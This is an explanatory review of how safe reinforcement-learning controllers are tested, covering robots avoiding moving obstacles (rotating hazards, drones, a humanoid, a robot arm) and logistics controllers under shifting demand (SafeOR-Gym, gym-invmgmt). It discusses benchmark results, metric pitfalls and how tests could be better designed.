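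Among the policies transferred from nuPlan to Waymo without the forecast, OnCRPO had both the highest success rate, reaching its destination in 90 per cent of scenes, and the highest constraint cost, 7.61, so a test that measured only arrivals would have ranked the most harmful policy first. On the same transfer, adding the forecast cut PPO-Lagrangian's constraint cost from 3.49 to 1.45, but its average route completion fell from 73 to 37 per cent.

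## What makes avoiding moving obstacles a hard test?

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than fixed ones because a robot needs to know where they will be when it arrives, as well as where they are now. Suppose a delivery vehicle is three seconds from a gap 2 metres wide, and a trolley is narrowing the gap by half a metre per second. The gap will be only half a metre wide when the vehicle arrives. If the vehicle misjudges the trolley's speed by 0.2 metres per second, its forecast of the width will be wrong by 0.6 metres, more than the width that remains. More calculation might improve the forecast, but the trolley keeps moving while the computer works. Lanes and traffic rules make prediction easier on roads, but drones, walking robots and robot arms usually operate without them.

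### Rotating hazards

Prediction can be hard because the robot may not see every hazard and because the hazards may move at random. *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) varies these two factors separately. A simulated robot crosses a rectangle 100 units long and 50 wide, past rotating sectors that resemble the spray of lawn sprinklers and reach 10 to 20 units. The robot moves one unit per time step, can turn up to 45 degrees at each step, and cannot stop. In the predictable settings, every sector turns at 10 degrees per second. In the random settings, each sector's speed changes slightly at every step but stays between 5 and 15 degrees per second. The robot sees either the whole area or only what lies within 20 units. Each of the four combinations has 1,000 randomly generated courses.

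When the hazards are predictable, a computer can treat time as an extra dimension and search for a path through space and time. The A* algorithm does this by repeatedly extending the partial path with the lowest sum of steps taken and straight-line distance still to go. With a full view, A* succeeded on every course, while a policy trained with PPO succeeded on 85.3 per cent. With a limited view, A* plans around the hazards detected so far and replans when a new one appears. It succeeded on 96.4 per cent of courses this way, against 81.3 per cent for the PPO policy.

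However, A* is slow. With a full view, it took an average of 39 seconds to plan a course before setting out. With a limited view, the longest replanning pause in a run averaged 5.7 seconds, long enough for a real hazard to turn by 57 degrees. The learned policy took less than 3 milliseconds per decision.

Random rotation makes long forecasts unreliable. Each random change in speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees per second, and an early change affects the sector's position at every later step. If a step lasts one second and the speed limits are ignored, the typical error in the predicted angle after *n* steps is about

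$$0.5^\circ\times\sqrt{\frac{n^3}{3}} .$$

That is 3 degrees after 5 steps and 26 degrees after 20. At the edge of a 15-unit sector, 26 degrees is about 7 units, or seven steps of travel.

A* needs a single known future, so in the random settings Iceland and colleagues replaced it with UCT, a search algorithm that samples possible futures. UCT tries sequences of turns in those futures and concentrates on the most promising sequences until its time runs out. The table gives all the results, with standard deviations of path length in brackets.

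| Method | Longest decision time (s) | Success, full view (%) | Success, limited view (%) | Path length, full view | Path length, limited view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT, 0.002 s budget | 0.0020 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 136.92 (27.07) | 134.63 (19.27) |
| UCT, 0.01 s budget | 0.0100 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 121.26 (11.91) | 121.02 (11.97) |
| UCT, 0.1 s budget | 0.1000 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 182.57 (57.89) | 179.42 (53.79) |
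| UCT, 1 s budget | 1.0000 | 75.6 | 74.8 | 198.75 (62.80) | 199.57 (62.64) |
| Learned policy, graphics processor | 0.0016 (full), 0.0017 (limited) | 76.3 | 75.9 | 152.26 (31.78) | 150.48 (32.76) |
| Learned policy, ordinary processor | 0.0027 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 152.26 (31.78) | 150.48 (32.76) |

With a full view, the learned policy completed only seven more courses in 1,000 than UCT with a one-second budget, which could be chance. Its clear advantages are speed and a path about a quarter shorter. UCT's very short paths with a 0.01-second budget are probably misleading, because the averages seem to cover only successful runs, and so only the few courses easy enough for it to finish in that time.

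Iceland and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about how hazards will move matters more than limited vision. The learned policy's results support this. Limiting its view lowered its performance by 4 percentage points with predictable hazards and 0.4 points with random ones. With a full view, random motion lowered its performance by 9 points. The evidence for search is weaker because the algorithm changed along with the hazards. The limited view of 20 units may also have been generous, since it equals the reach of the largest sector.

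### What the learned policy's success rate leaves open

These results favour learning over this form of search when hazards move at random, but they don't show that the learned policy is safe. It failed on about one course in four, even though the test courses came from the same random generator as its training courses. Iceland and colleagues trained a policy for each setting and tested it only there. Running each policy in the other three settings would give twelve zero-shot tests with little new software.

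The failures are also hard to interpret. A run fails if the robot hits a hazard, leaves the area or has not arrived after 400 steps, and the published results do not separate these outcomes. The policy also had no cost limit. It received a reward of 25 for reaching the goal and a penalty of only 2 for a collision, although a collision also ended the run, so the robot could no longer earn the 25.

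In the predictable setting with a full view, A* completed all 1,000 courses, so a safe path existed on each of the 147 or so that the learned policy failed. A tester could get a similar reference for random hazards by recording how they moved and then running A* on the recording. A* would be using future movements that are unavailable to a controller during the run, so its success rate would be an upper bound. The comparison would still separate courses with no safe path from those the controller handled badly.

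### Worlds with varied motion

Many tests move every obstacle by the same simple rule. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, for example, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 10 to 15 boxes cross a field, each at a constant speed between 1 and 1.5 metres per second. They found that safe RL increased a wheeled robot's chance of arriving without a collision. But a policy can learn the rule in such a test and then fail when an obstacle curves or slows down. Nair, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore built *DynaBARN*, a set of 60 simulated worlds where obstacles move in different patterns.

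In *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, Abdul Ghani, Lee and Xiao (2025) tested two learned planners on 60 worlds of this kind. The easiest had 5 to 10 obstacles moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and the hardest had 10 to 20 moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. The better planner succeeded in 37 of 120 trials (30.83 per cent) and the other in 27 (22.5 per cent). Both planners had a separate safety module that stopped the robot and then reversed it if a collision was imminent.

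The planners learned from examples rather than by trial and error. Their training software starts with a path the robot has already driven and works out where and when an obstacle would have made that path a good choice. It then generates many obstacle movements through that point. The better planner's training data covered 62 per cent of the possible combinations of obstacle distance, direction, speed and heading, compared with 11 per cent for the other. However, the better planner did worse in the hardest worlds. Abdul Ghani and colleagues suggest that it may struggle when several obstacles appear together, because the training software fits each path to only a few obstacles at a time.

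These low scores show that the worlds are difficult for two imitation planners. Neither planner was a safe RL method, so the scores don't show how such a method would do.

### Drones among fast obstacles

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, trained a drone to predict collisions from its last 15 depth images. In training, the simulator supplies each obstacle's position **p** and velocity **v** relative to the drone. If both keep a constant velocity, they come closest after a time *t*\* and at a distance *d*\*, where

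$$t^*=-\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf v}{\|\mathbf v\|^2},\qquad d^*=\|\mathbf p+t^*\mathbf v\| .$$

An obstacle 6 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, approaching straight back along the drone's course at 4 metres per second, will pass after 1.5 seconds at a distance of 1 metre. The software converts this into a risk of

$$e^{-\alpha t^*}\left(1-\frac{d^*}{r}\right)^2$$

if *d*\* is smaller than a safety distance *r*, and zero otherwise. The constant α determines how much more an early encounter counts than a late one. With *r* at 1.5 metres, an obstacle on course for a direct hit after the same time would have nine times the risk. In flight the drone has no access to the true positions, so a network estimates the risk in each direction from the depth images, and the policy uses that estimate as an input.

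The simulated tests used corridors 30 metres long and 10 metres wide, with moving obstacles that travelled back and forth at 1 to 5 metres per second. Each setting had 20 trials, and the table shows the percentage of flights that reached the goal without a collision. FAPP tracks each obstacle and computes a path around it. NavRL is a learned controller that relies on a separate object detector.

| Obstacles | Mei and colleagues | FAPP | NavRL |
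|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fixed, 10 moving | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| 15 fixed, 15 moving | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 fixed, 20 moving | 65 | 30 | 40 |
| 25 fixed, 25 moving | 55 | 20 | 15 |
| 35 moving | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Moving obstacles were much harder to avoid than fixed ones, even when there were fewer of them. Among 50 fixed obstacles, FAPP succeeded in 70 per cent of flights and NavRL in 65 per cent, but among 35 moving ones each succeeded in only 20 per cent.

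The comparison between controllers is less clear because they flew at different speeds. Mei and colleagues limited FAPP to 3.5 metres per second and NavRL to 2, in line with each controller's recommended settings, while their own drone had a target speed of 5. At the average speeds in the first setting, their drone would cover 30 metres in about 7 seconds, FAPP in 17 and NavRL in 21. The slower drones therefore spent two to three times as long among the obstacles, and many obstacles could move faster than them. P2M, a learned controller, had the same target speed as Mei and colleagues' drone. It succeeded in 90, 70 and 60 per cent of flights in the first three settings, only one or two fewer flights than their drone in each.

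Removing the network that compares successive images reduced the success rate from 50 to 20 per cent among 35 moving obstacles, but only from 55 to 50 per cent among 25 fixed and 25 moving ones. These figures are rough because each setting had only 20 flights, but they fit the idea that a single image gives a drone too little information about where obstacles are going. Mei and colleagues also report the smallest distance to an obstacle, averaged over successful flights only, so a drone that crashes often can still have a good clearance score.

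In the physical tests, the drone flew through a forest, among stacked boxes and past pedestrians. When one pedestrian stepped out from a hidden spot, the drone braked to a hover and then moved aside. Mei and colleagues do not report the number of flights or a success rate, so the tests show that the policy can run on a real drone but not how often it fails.

### A humanoid among pedestrians

*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk through crowds of moving obstacles. It uses a control barrier function as a safety filter during training but removes the filter in deployment. In the existing method CBF-RL, the simulated robot carries out the filter's corrected actions, so training rarely includes the consequences of the policy's own mistakes. In *DODGER*, the robot carries out the policy's own actions, and the policy loses reward when they differ from the corrected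 ones.

The main simulation had 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 metres per second. Park and colleagues evaluated each policy over 256 episodes at a time and stopped training when its average success rate over three evaluations reached 95 per cent. *DODGER* needed 114 million training steps to reach that rate, while CBF-RL had reached only 72.3 per cent after 600 million.

Slightly faster obstacles made the task much harder. With speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second, still slower than most adults walk, *DODGER* needed 536 million steps, nearly five times as many as at 0.6. CBF-RL finished at 0.4 per cent even with twice the training budget, while a version that penalises only the most dangerous obstacle finished at 88.5 per cent. Testing only at 0.6 metres per second would have hidden most of this difference.

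Park and colleagues describe one physical run, in which the robot reached its goal among five pedestrians without a collision. At first, its laser scanner merged two pedestrians into one obstacle, and changes in that obstacle's apparent size looked like movement. Partly because of such errors, the barrier function fell below zero three times, which would normally mean danger, even though the estimated distance to every pedestrian stayed positive. That estimate came from the robot's own sensors, so an independent measurement of position would show which warnings were false and whether the robot missed any real danger. Pedestrians can also step aside, so the robot is not always responsible when a collision is avoided.

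### What counts as a collision

A robot arm can finish its task and still knock over a glass with its forearm. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a shield to a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The shield encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in another. It then changes each command as little as possible to keep the arm's ellipsoids apart from the hazard's. But if no command satisfies all the shield's conditions, the arm carries out the policy's original command.

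The simulated test has six patterns of hazard motion, with 624 episodes each. The hazard stays still, circles, moves back and forth, or moves away by one of three distances. When it moves, it travels at 50 millimetres per second. An episode counts as a collision if the hazard is ever more than 1 millimetre from where it should be (its scripted position, if it is moving), adding up the distances along three axes. An episode can therefore count as a collision even if the arm never touches the hazard, for instance if the arm pushes another object against it.

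Agarwal also recorded direct contact, which gives a different picture.

| Controller | Episodes with displacement over 1 mm (%) | Episodes with contact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 65.62 | 53.85 |
| OSCBF | 48.96 | 31.86 |
| AEGIS | 35.74 | 23.61 |
| Agarwal's shield | 27.27 | 13.17 |

The shield reduces collisions by 58 per cent if displacement counts as a collision and by 76 per cent if only contact does. When displacement counts, fewer than half of the shielded episodes with a collision involved contact, compared with 82 per cent of the unshielded ones. The four controllers, which include the existing safety filters AEGIS and OSCBF, rank in the same order under both definitions.

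Neither definition measures severity. In tests with stationary hazards, Agarwal therefore recalculated the results with a threshold of 10 millimetres. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions by 6.1 percentage points at the 1-millimetre threshold and by 5.1 points at 10 millimetres, so most of the benefit did not depend on counting tiny movements. The right definition depends on the hazard. A 1-millimetre shift is trivial for a box but could matter for a full glass at the edge of a table, and a hard blow to a heavy object may not move it at all. Recording contact, displacement and force would let readers apply their own threshold.

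Movement sometimes made a hazard easier to avoid. The unshielded arm disturbed a stationary hazard in 83 per cent of episodes but one that moved 300 millimetres away in 46 per cent, because the moving hazard often left the arm's path. The shield did worst, at 37 per cent, with the hazard that kept coming back. A tester should check whether the motion brings the hazard into the robot's path or out of it.

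In physical tests, the arm touched a hand-carried hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 episodes with the shield and 13 without it. The counts are small, but the differences are in the same direction as in the simulation.

### Time to react

In *REBot*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured how often a four-legged robot could dodge an approaching object in the time available. In simulation it avoided 5 per cent of objects when it had 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, 65 per cent with 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and 81 per cent with 1.5 to 4 seconds. It also dodged objects from the front better than those from behind, because its legs let it jump backwards more easily than forwards.

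The physical robot avoided sticks, thrown balls and kicks 56 per cent of the time. External motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the object, so the result doesn't include the time and errors of detecting an object with the robot's own sensors. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the simulated and physical results mainly to unmodelled motor behaviour, control delays and differences in friction. The robot was also standing still with no other task, so it never had to dodge while trying to reach a destination.

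Outdated information can do as much harm as a late response. Agarwal varied how often the shield updated the position of a hazard moving 300 millimetres away. With updates at least once a second, the collision rate was between 22.8 and 24.8 per cent. It rose to 28.4 per cent with updates every two seconds and to 30.0 per cent with updates every four, close to the 30.3 per cent for a shield that never updated the position. At 50 millimetres per second, the hazard moves 100 millimetres in two seconds. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers that distance in a tenth of a second, so an update rate adequate for this test could be far too slow near people.

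### The robot that freezes

A robot can avoid collisions by hardly moving, a failure that roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The clearest example comes from a version of *DODGER* with a stricter barrier function, which restricts motion towards any obstacle and so leaves the robot few directions to move in a dense crowd. The robot collided in only 1 per cent of episodes, which would look excellent in a test that counted only collisions, but it ran out of time in 76 per cent and reached its goal in 23 per cent.

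The effect was milder on the robot arm. Averaged over the six patterns of motion, the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish its task in 22 per cent of episodes with Agarwal's shield, up from 5 per cent without it. The arm also completed its task safely more often, in 50 per cent of episodes rather than 29 per cent, so the shield was still worthwhile.

Stopping briefly can be the right response, as it was for the drone that hovered in front of a pedestrian, but a moving obstacle can still hit a stationary robot. The rotating-hazard test rules out stopping, so it cannot show whether a controller waits at the right times. A better test would allow stopping, set a time limit and report separately how often the robot arrives safely, collides or runs out of time. It would also include a robot that never moves. If obstacles hit that robot in 2 per cent of episodes, a 2 per cent collision rate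 is little evidence that a controller is good at avoiding obstacles, unless the controller also reaches its goal.

### What a test should vary

Speed, occlusion and sensing delay all affect the time a robot has to respond. If it first detects an obstacle at a distance *D*, the two approach each other at speed *v*, and the robot takes a time τ to sense the obstacle and begin to move, the time left is

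$$T=\frac{D}{v}-\tau .$$

A delivery vehicle that detects a pedestrian 6 metres away, at a closing speed of 4 metres per second and with a delay of 0.2 seconds, has 1.3 seconds left to avoid a collision. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the distance is 3 metres, the vehicle has 0.55 seconds. Without the van, doubling the closing speed or adding 0.75 seconds of delay would also leave 0.55 seconds. But these cases are not equally dangerous, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop and a longer delay leaves it acting on older information. A tester should therefore vary each factor separately and plot collisions against the time left, which would show whether a controller fails only when time is short.

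Obstacle density needs its own series of tests, because a robot may dodge one obstacle but have nowhere to go when there are ten. Abdul Ghani and colleagues' middle difficulty level combines ten worlds with few fast obstacles and ten with many slow ones. Separate results for each group would help show whether speed or crowding causes more failures.

The obstacles' behaviour should vary too. In the rotating-hazard, drone and simulated arm tests, the hazards follow the same course whatever the robot does. People may step aside, which makes a controller look safer than it is, or step the same way as the robot, which makes its forecast wrong. A tester could run the same courses with none, half and all of the obstacles giving way, to see whether the controller is safe only when others avoid it.

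Finally, some obstacles should change behaviour partway through a run. The random hazards of Iceland and colleagues change speed only gradually and within the limits used in training. A harder test would make one hazard reverse direction without warning just as the robot starts moving into a gap. Running each course with and without the reversal, as in the paired robot-arm tests described earlier, would show which collisions the change caused. The tester would have to leave the robot enough time and space to escape, and could check this by using A* to search the recorded motion from the moment of the reversal.

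## What counts as safety when logistics demand shifts, and how can it be tested?

A logistics controller decides how much to order, make, store and ship, and it can break a safety limit without causing a collision. Storage capacity limits how much a site can hold, and an order limit caps how much a supplier or lorry can deliver at once. A backlog limit caps the number of orders waiting for stock. A service level sets how often, or for what share of orders, stock must be available. A shift in demand can cause a controller to break any of these limits, and which one it breaks partly depends on whether demand rises or falls.

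### A depot with three weeks to cover

Suppose the delivery vehicle's depot sells an average of 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of 20. It orders once a week and each order takes two weeks to arrive, so stock on hand and on order must together cover three weeks. Demand over three weeks averages 300 and, if the weeks are independent, has a standard deviation of 20√3, or about 35. A common rule is to order, each week, whatever brings the stock on hand and on order, minus any backlog, up to a fixed level. If demand is normally distributed, the level that meets it 95 per cent of the time is

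$$300+1.645\times 20\sqrt{3}\approx 357 .$$

On average, 57 units are then left when the next delivery arrives.

If average demand rises to 130 and the rule stays the same, three-week demand averages 390, and a level of 357 is enough only about 17 per cent of the time. The average shortage grows from less than 1 unit to about 36. If average demand falls to 70, shortages almost disappear, but average leftover stock rises from 57 to 147. Stock is highest just after a delivery, when it averages 217 units, up from 157. If the depot has room for 200, the chance that a delivery overfills it rises from 6 to 73 per cent.

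Fixing one violation can cause another. With average demand at 130, a level of 447 would restore the 95 per cent service level, but 32 per cent of deliveries would then overfill the depot. If the operator tolerates overfilling on at most 10 per cent of deliveries, the level can be no higher than about 424, which meets demand only 84 per cent of the time. No fixed level now satisfies both limits, although the old level of 357 did before demand rose.

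A depot that ran out in two weeks of the year, both just after demand rose, would still meet a 5 per cent limit averaged over the year. *QPLEX Decision Processes* (2026) instead requires the chance of anything waiting in the buffer to stay at or below 5 per cent in every period. In simulation, the highest estimated chance in any period was 5.23 per cent.

### When a shortage is a safety matter

For most shops, a shortage only loses money. If each missing unit costs *b* and each leftover unit costs *h*, the most profitable stock level meets demand with probability *b*/(*b* + *h*). When a missing unit costs twice as much as a leftover one, that probability is two-thirds, so the most profitable level is about 315, and the depot runs short one time in three. The level of 357 is the most profitable only if a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a leftover one.

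If a hospital pharmacy runs out of insulin or a backup generator runs out of diesel, somebody may be hurt before the next delivery. Such a shortage needs its own limit, because otherwise enough profit elsewhere could offset it. The same product may need this limit in one place but not in another. Running out of diesel at one of several filling stations, for example, is only an inconvenience.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line in nine problems from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. In principle, a late delivery reduces the reward, while breaking a hard physical limit, such as letting stock fall below zero, adds constraint cost. In practice, the tasks treat shortages differently. Unmet electricity demand adds constraint cost in a task about building power stations but only reduces the reward in two tasks about running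 a power grid. Two factory-scheduling tasks subtract 1.5 times the product's price from the reward for each missing unit. In the inventory task, any backlog reduces the reward, but it adds constraint cost only when it exceeds its limit. In some tasks, therefore, zero constraint cost means that demand was met, while in others customers may still have gone short.

### How SafeOR-Gym works

In the inventory task, the policy supplies one retailer through two distributors, three producers and two raw-material suppliers. Each day for 30 days, it chooses an order quantity for each of eleven routes. The constraint cost of a day is

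$$c_t=\sum_i \phi_i\big[\max(0,\,L_i-x_i)+\max(0,\,x_i-U_i)\big],$$

where each *x*ᵢ is a quantity such as stock on hand, stock in transit, backlog or order size, *L*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are its lower and upper limits, and φᵢ is the charge per unit outside them. If φ is 1 and the limit is 200, a stock of 217 adds 17.

The other tasks cover compressor maintenance, generator scheduling, a power grid with batteries, liquid blending, two versions of factory scheduling, power-station planning and an air separation plant. Many of them correct an impossible action before carrying it out and add a constraint cost for the attempt. The air separation task also adds a constraint cost for stock above capacity and then removes the excess, whereas a real plant would still have to put it somewhere the next day.

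Ramanujam and colleagues trained eight safe RL algorithms, including CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and P3O, with a limit of 25 on constraint cost per episode. They used Gurobi, an exact solver, to calculate the best reward any plan could earn while obeying every constraint. Most driving and robot tests lack a known best score like this to compare against. The team counts a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if at least one algorithm comes within 35 per cent of that score with a constraint cost below 25.

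| Task | Solved? | Algorithms within the cost limit (of 8) | Top-ranked algorithm | Its constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory network | Yes | 8 | OnCRPO | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | Yes | 1 | SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID | 11,461 |
| Maintenance with random failures | Yes | 2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 21 |
| Generator scheduling | Yes | 5 | FOCOPS | 0 |
| Grid with batteries | Yes | 6 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.03 |
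| Blending | No | 0 | FOCOPS | 180 |
| Factory scheduling | No | 0 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 71 |
| Factory scheduling by machine | No | 0 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 71 |

Five of these eight tasks count as solved, although two of the five are versions of the same maintenance problem. In supplementary experiments, power-station planning and a larger generator-scheduling task also passed. Every algorithm failed badly on the air separation task, with constraint costs above 11,000.

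The three algorithms that learn from stored past experience (DDPG-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID) met the limit in 4 of their 24 results in the table. The five that learn only from fresh experience met it in 18 of 40. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that old data give a misleading estimate of the current policy's constraint cost. The same problem could arise after a demand shift, because the stored experience would describe the old demand.

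### A ranking with two scores

To rank algorithms, the suite first treats reward and violations as separate measures. It discards any algorithm that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. The remaining algorithms are called Pareto-efficient, and choosing among them requires deciding how much reward to give up to avoid a violation.

To avoid fixing that price in advance, Ramanujam and colleagues try 101 of them. They rescale reward and constraint cost to run from 0 to 1 within each task and calculate

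$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for values of α from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only reward counts). Here *R̃* and *C̃* are the rescaled reward and constraint cost. The algorithm that scores highest at the most values of α ranks first.

In generator scheduling, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are the two Pareto-efficient algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward, but its constraint cost was 9, compared with 0 for FOCOPS. If reward and constraint cost are scaled across all eight algorithms, the two differ by only 0.006 in reward and by 0.06 in constraint cost. FOCOPS therefore scores higher until α passes 0.91, and it ranks first.

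The method gives misleading rankings when one algorithm is extremely unsafe. In the maintenance task, constraint costs ranged from 20 to 11,676, so FOCOPS's cost of 616, almost 25 times the limit, becomes just 0.05 on the scale. SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID had identical results, with a constraint cost of 11,461, more than 450 times the limit. Applying the formula to the published averages ranks these two first at 40 values of α, TRPO-Lagrangian first at 36 and FOCOPS first at 25. The two SAC algorithms therefore win jointly, and TRPO-Lagrangian, the only algorithm within the limit, comes second.

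Those two policies spent little on production partly because they left demand unmet. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can make large violations look small. A tester with a fixed limit could remove every policy that exceeds it, then rank the rest by reward. In the maintenance task, only TRPO-Lagrangian would remain.

### An inventory task without a safety problem

All eight algorithms had zero constraint cost in the inventory task, including SAC-Lagrangian, which lost 14,387. The constraints therefore don't distinguish good policies from bad ones. If the backlog limit were tightened until some profitable policies broke it, the task would test safety as well as profit.

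OnCRPO, which optimizes for reward while the constraint holds and lowers constraint cost when it doesn't, earned 7,599, which is 32.6 per cent below the best possible reward of 11,266. The task therefore only just counts as solved. CPO, at 35.2 per cent below, just missed the threshold.

A much simpler rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock on hand and on order falls to a set threshold, did better than all of them. It earned 10,949, less than 3 per cent below the best. Another simple rule, which orders up to a target level, earned 7,610, about the same as OnCRPO. Ramanujam and colleagues report no constraint costs for these rules, so the comparison covers only reward. Even so, a learned policy that beats only other learned policies may be worse than the rule a warehouse already uses.

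### Why discrete choices are hard to learn

Most of these algorithms improve a policy by small steps, each in the direction that seems to raise reward or lower constraint cost. This works when a slightly larger order has a slightly different result. Suppose a lorry leaves only with a load of at least 50 units. Planning to send 40 or 41 units delivers nothing in either case, so the result doesn't show the learner that 41 is closer to the threshold. At 50 the lorry leaves, and the depot has 50 fewer units and no lorry for the next order.

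The factory-scheduling tasks have a similar threshold. If there isn't enough material for the smallest permitted batch, the software cancels the batch. Once a batch starts, it occupies its equipment for several periods, so its effects may appear much later and are hard to link to the original decision during learning. These sudden changes also make the penalty swing in methods with an adjustable penalty.

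In the blending task, five algorithms earned almost nothing and still had constraint costs between 180 and 270. One constraint is that a blender may not fill and empty at the same time. During training, CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian eliminated their storage violations but broke this rule more and more often. A single total would hide this shift from one kind of violation to another. The violations were avoidable, since the exact solver obeys every constraint.

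Discrete choices are probably only part of the explanation. Generator scheduling also involves switching machines on and off, yet FOCOPS came within 12 per cent of the best reward on that task with no constraint cost. The harder tasks combine discrete choices with shared equipment and long production chains, or with nonlinear blending equations. Ramanujam and colleagues did not test these features separately. Removing the minimum batch size from one version of the factory task and adding spare equipment to another would show which matters more.

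### Demand that holds no surprises

Nearly all of SafeOR-Gym's tests are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. Ramanujam and colleagues chose this because they wanted a clear baseline before adding more difficulty, and because existing algorithms already struggle without uncertainty. Known demand also lets the solver calculate the best possible reward exactly.

The inventory policy's input also includes demand for the coming days, so its forecast is always right. A policy that stays within its limits under these conditions might fail as soon as a forecast is wrong. Only the second maintenance task varies the conditions, by making machines fail at random. Most algorithms performed about the same with these failures as without them, but the failures were present throughout training, so they were not an unexpected change.

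In the air separation task, shortages and overstocking trade off even without a shift in demand. Early in training, the policies made too much and exceeded their storage limits, and shortages appeared only after they learned to produce less. Some algorithms kept shortages near zero throughout, but only because they continued to hold too much stock. A test that counted only shortages would have rated those algorithms among the safest.

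SafeOR-Gym stores its demand figures in separate data files, so a tester could add a shift without rewriting the tasks. A policy could be trained with an average demand of 100 and tested at 130, once with a correct forecast and once with the old one. The difference in constraint cost would show how much the policy depends on an accurate forecast. The tester would also need to run the policy with no shift, because several algorithms' constraint costs differed greatly between the end of training and the final evaluation on the same task.

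### Suites where demand changes

OR-Gym, a suite from 2020, covers classic problems such as bin packing and supply chains. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) describes OR-Gym's inventory demand as random but stationary. SustainGym, from 2023, covers electric-vehicle charging, data-centre scheduling and other energy problems, and includes distribution shifts. According to Ramanujam and colleagues, however, both suites handle violations mainly through the reward.

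Barati and Hu's suite extends OR-Gym with demand trends, seasonal patterns, sudden shocks and a record of real sales. It also penalizes shortages in the reward.

| Suite | Separate constraint cost | Changing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Gym | No | Random demand around a fixed average |
| SustainGym | No | Distribution shifts in energy problems |
| SafeOR-Gym | Yes | Random machine failures in one task |
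| gym-invmgmt | No, though it records service levels | Trends, seasons, shocks and real sales |

A short search found no logistics test suite that combines explicit constraint costs with unannounced demand shifts. The closest match is an experiment in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which adds an explicit constraint to an inventory task and trains policies against an adversary that makes the environment worse. The robust algorithms found good solutions, but the constraint mainly discourages large transactions and encourages holding stock, so it does not measure whether customer demand goes unmet.

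### Re-forecasting and re-optimising

Businesses can already deal with changing demand by using a planner that updates its forecast as sales come in and recalculates its orders. Any learned policy has to compete with this method.

Suppose the depot estimates average demand from the last four weeks. If demand then jumps from 100 to 130 units a week, the estimate rises by about 7.5 a week and the order-up-to level by about 22.5. The level reaches 447 after four weeks, and the last of the extra stock arrives two weeks later. A shorter average would catch up faster than a longer one, but random variation would affect it more. Because the estimate is uncertain, the depot needs a buffer of about 75 units with a four-week average, or about 64 with a twelve-week average, instead of 57 to keep its 95 per cent service level.

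Barati and Hu compared several planners with learned policies in 22 scenarios of 30 periods each. The strongest planner, multi-stage stochastic programming, generates many possible demand paths, finds orders that work well across them, carries out the first and then plans again. A simpler planner uses a single average path. Some controllers receive information about demand in the current scenario, while others estimate it from past sales. The table gives profit as a percentage of what a planner that knows future demand would earn.

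| Controller | Receives demand information? | Stable demand | Changing demand | Changing demand, with lost goodwill | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with many demand paths | No | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 |
| Planner with many demand paths | Yes | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Planner with one average path | No | 78 | 36 | 52 | 49 |
| Planner with one average path | Yes | 80 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Simple reorder rule | No | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
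| PPO-Transformer (learned) | Yes | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 |
| Residual RL (learned correction to a simple rule) | Yes | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 |
| DAgger-B (learned by imitation) | No | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 |

With demand information, a planner reaches 95 and PPO-Transformer, the best learned policy overall, reaches 75. Without it, the strongest planner reaches 66, the learned policy SAC reaches 60, and Residual RL falls to 58. Re-optimising therefore led in both conditions, but by much less when the controllers had to detect changes themselves. Comparing PPO-Transformer's 75 with the planner's 66 would be unfair, because only PPO-Transformer had demand information.

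A planner that considers only average demand is a weak baseline. In the depot example, it would set the level at 300 instead of 357 and run short half the time, so comparing a learned policy only with this planner would make the policy look better than it is.

The learned policies are faster. Without demand information, the strongest planner took 10.3 seconds to make its 30 rounds of decisions, and PPO-Transformer took 0.23 seconds. The difference doesn't matter for one network that orders once a week, but a company with 100,000 separate networks of this size would need about nine and a half hours of computing per round with the planner and 13 minutes with PPO-Transformer.

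These comparisons have two further limits. Barati and Hu generally trained each learned policy once per network, so another training run might change the ranking. They also trained the main learned policies on randomised demand patterns, so varied demand was not new to these policies in the test. DAgger-B, which learned by copying an expert, fell from 95 per cent under stable demand to 33 per cent when demand changed.

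### When profit hides a shortage

The figures above measure profit, which can stay positive while some customers receive nothing. Barati and Hu trained a policy on one supply network and tested it on four others without retraining. It earned 41 to 84 per cent of a simple rule's profit but failed to send goods reliably to new retail links. If those links supplied clinics, the policy would be unsafe however much it earned elsewhere.

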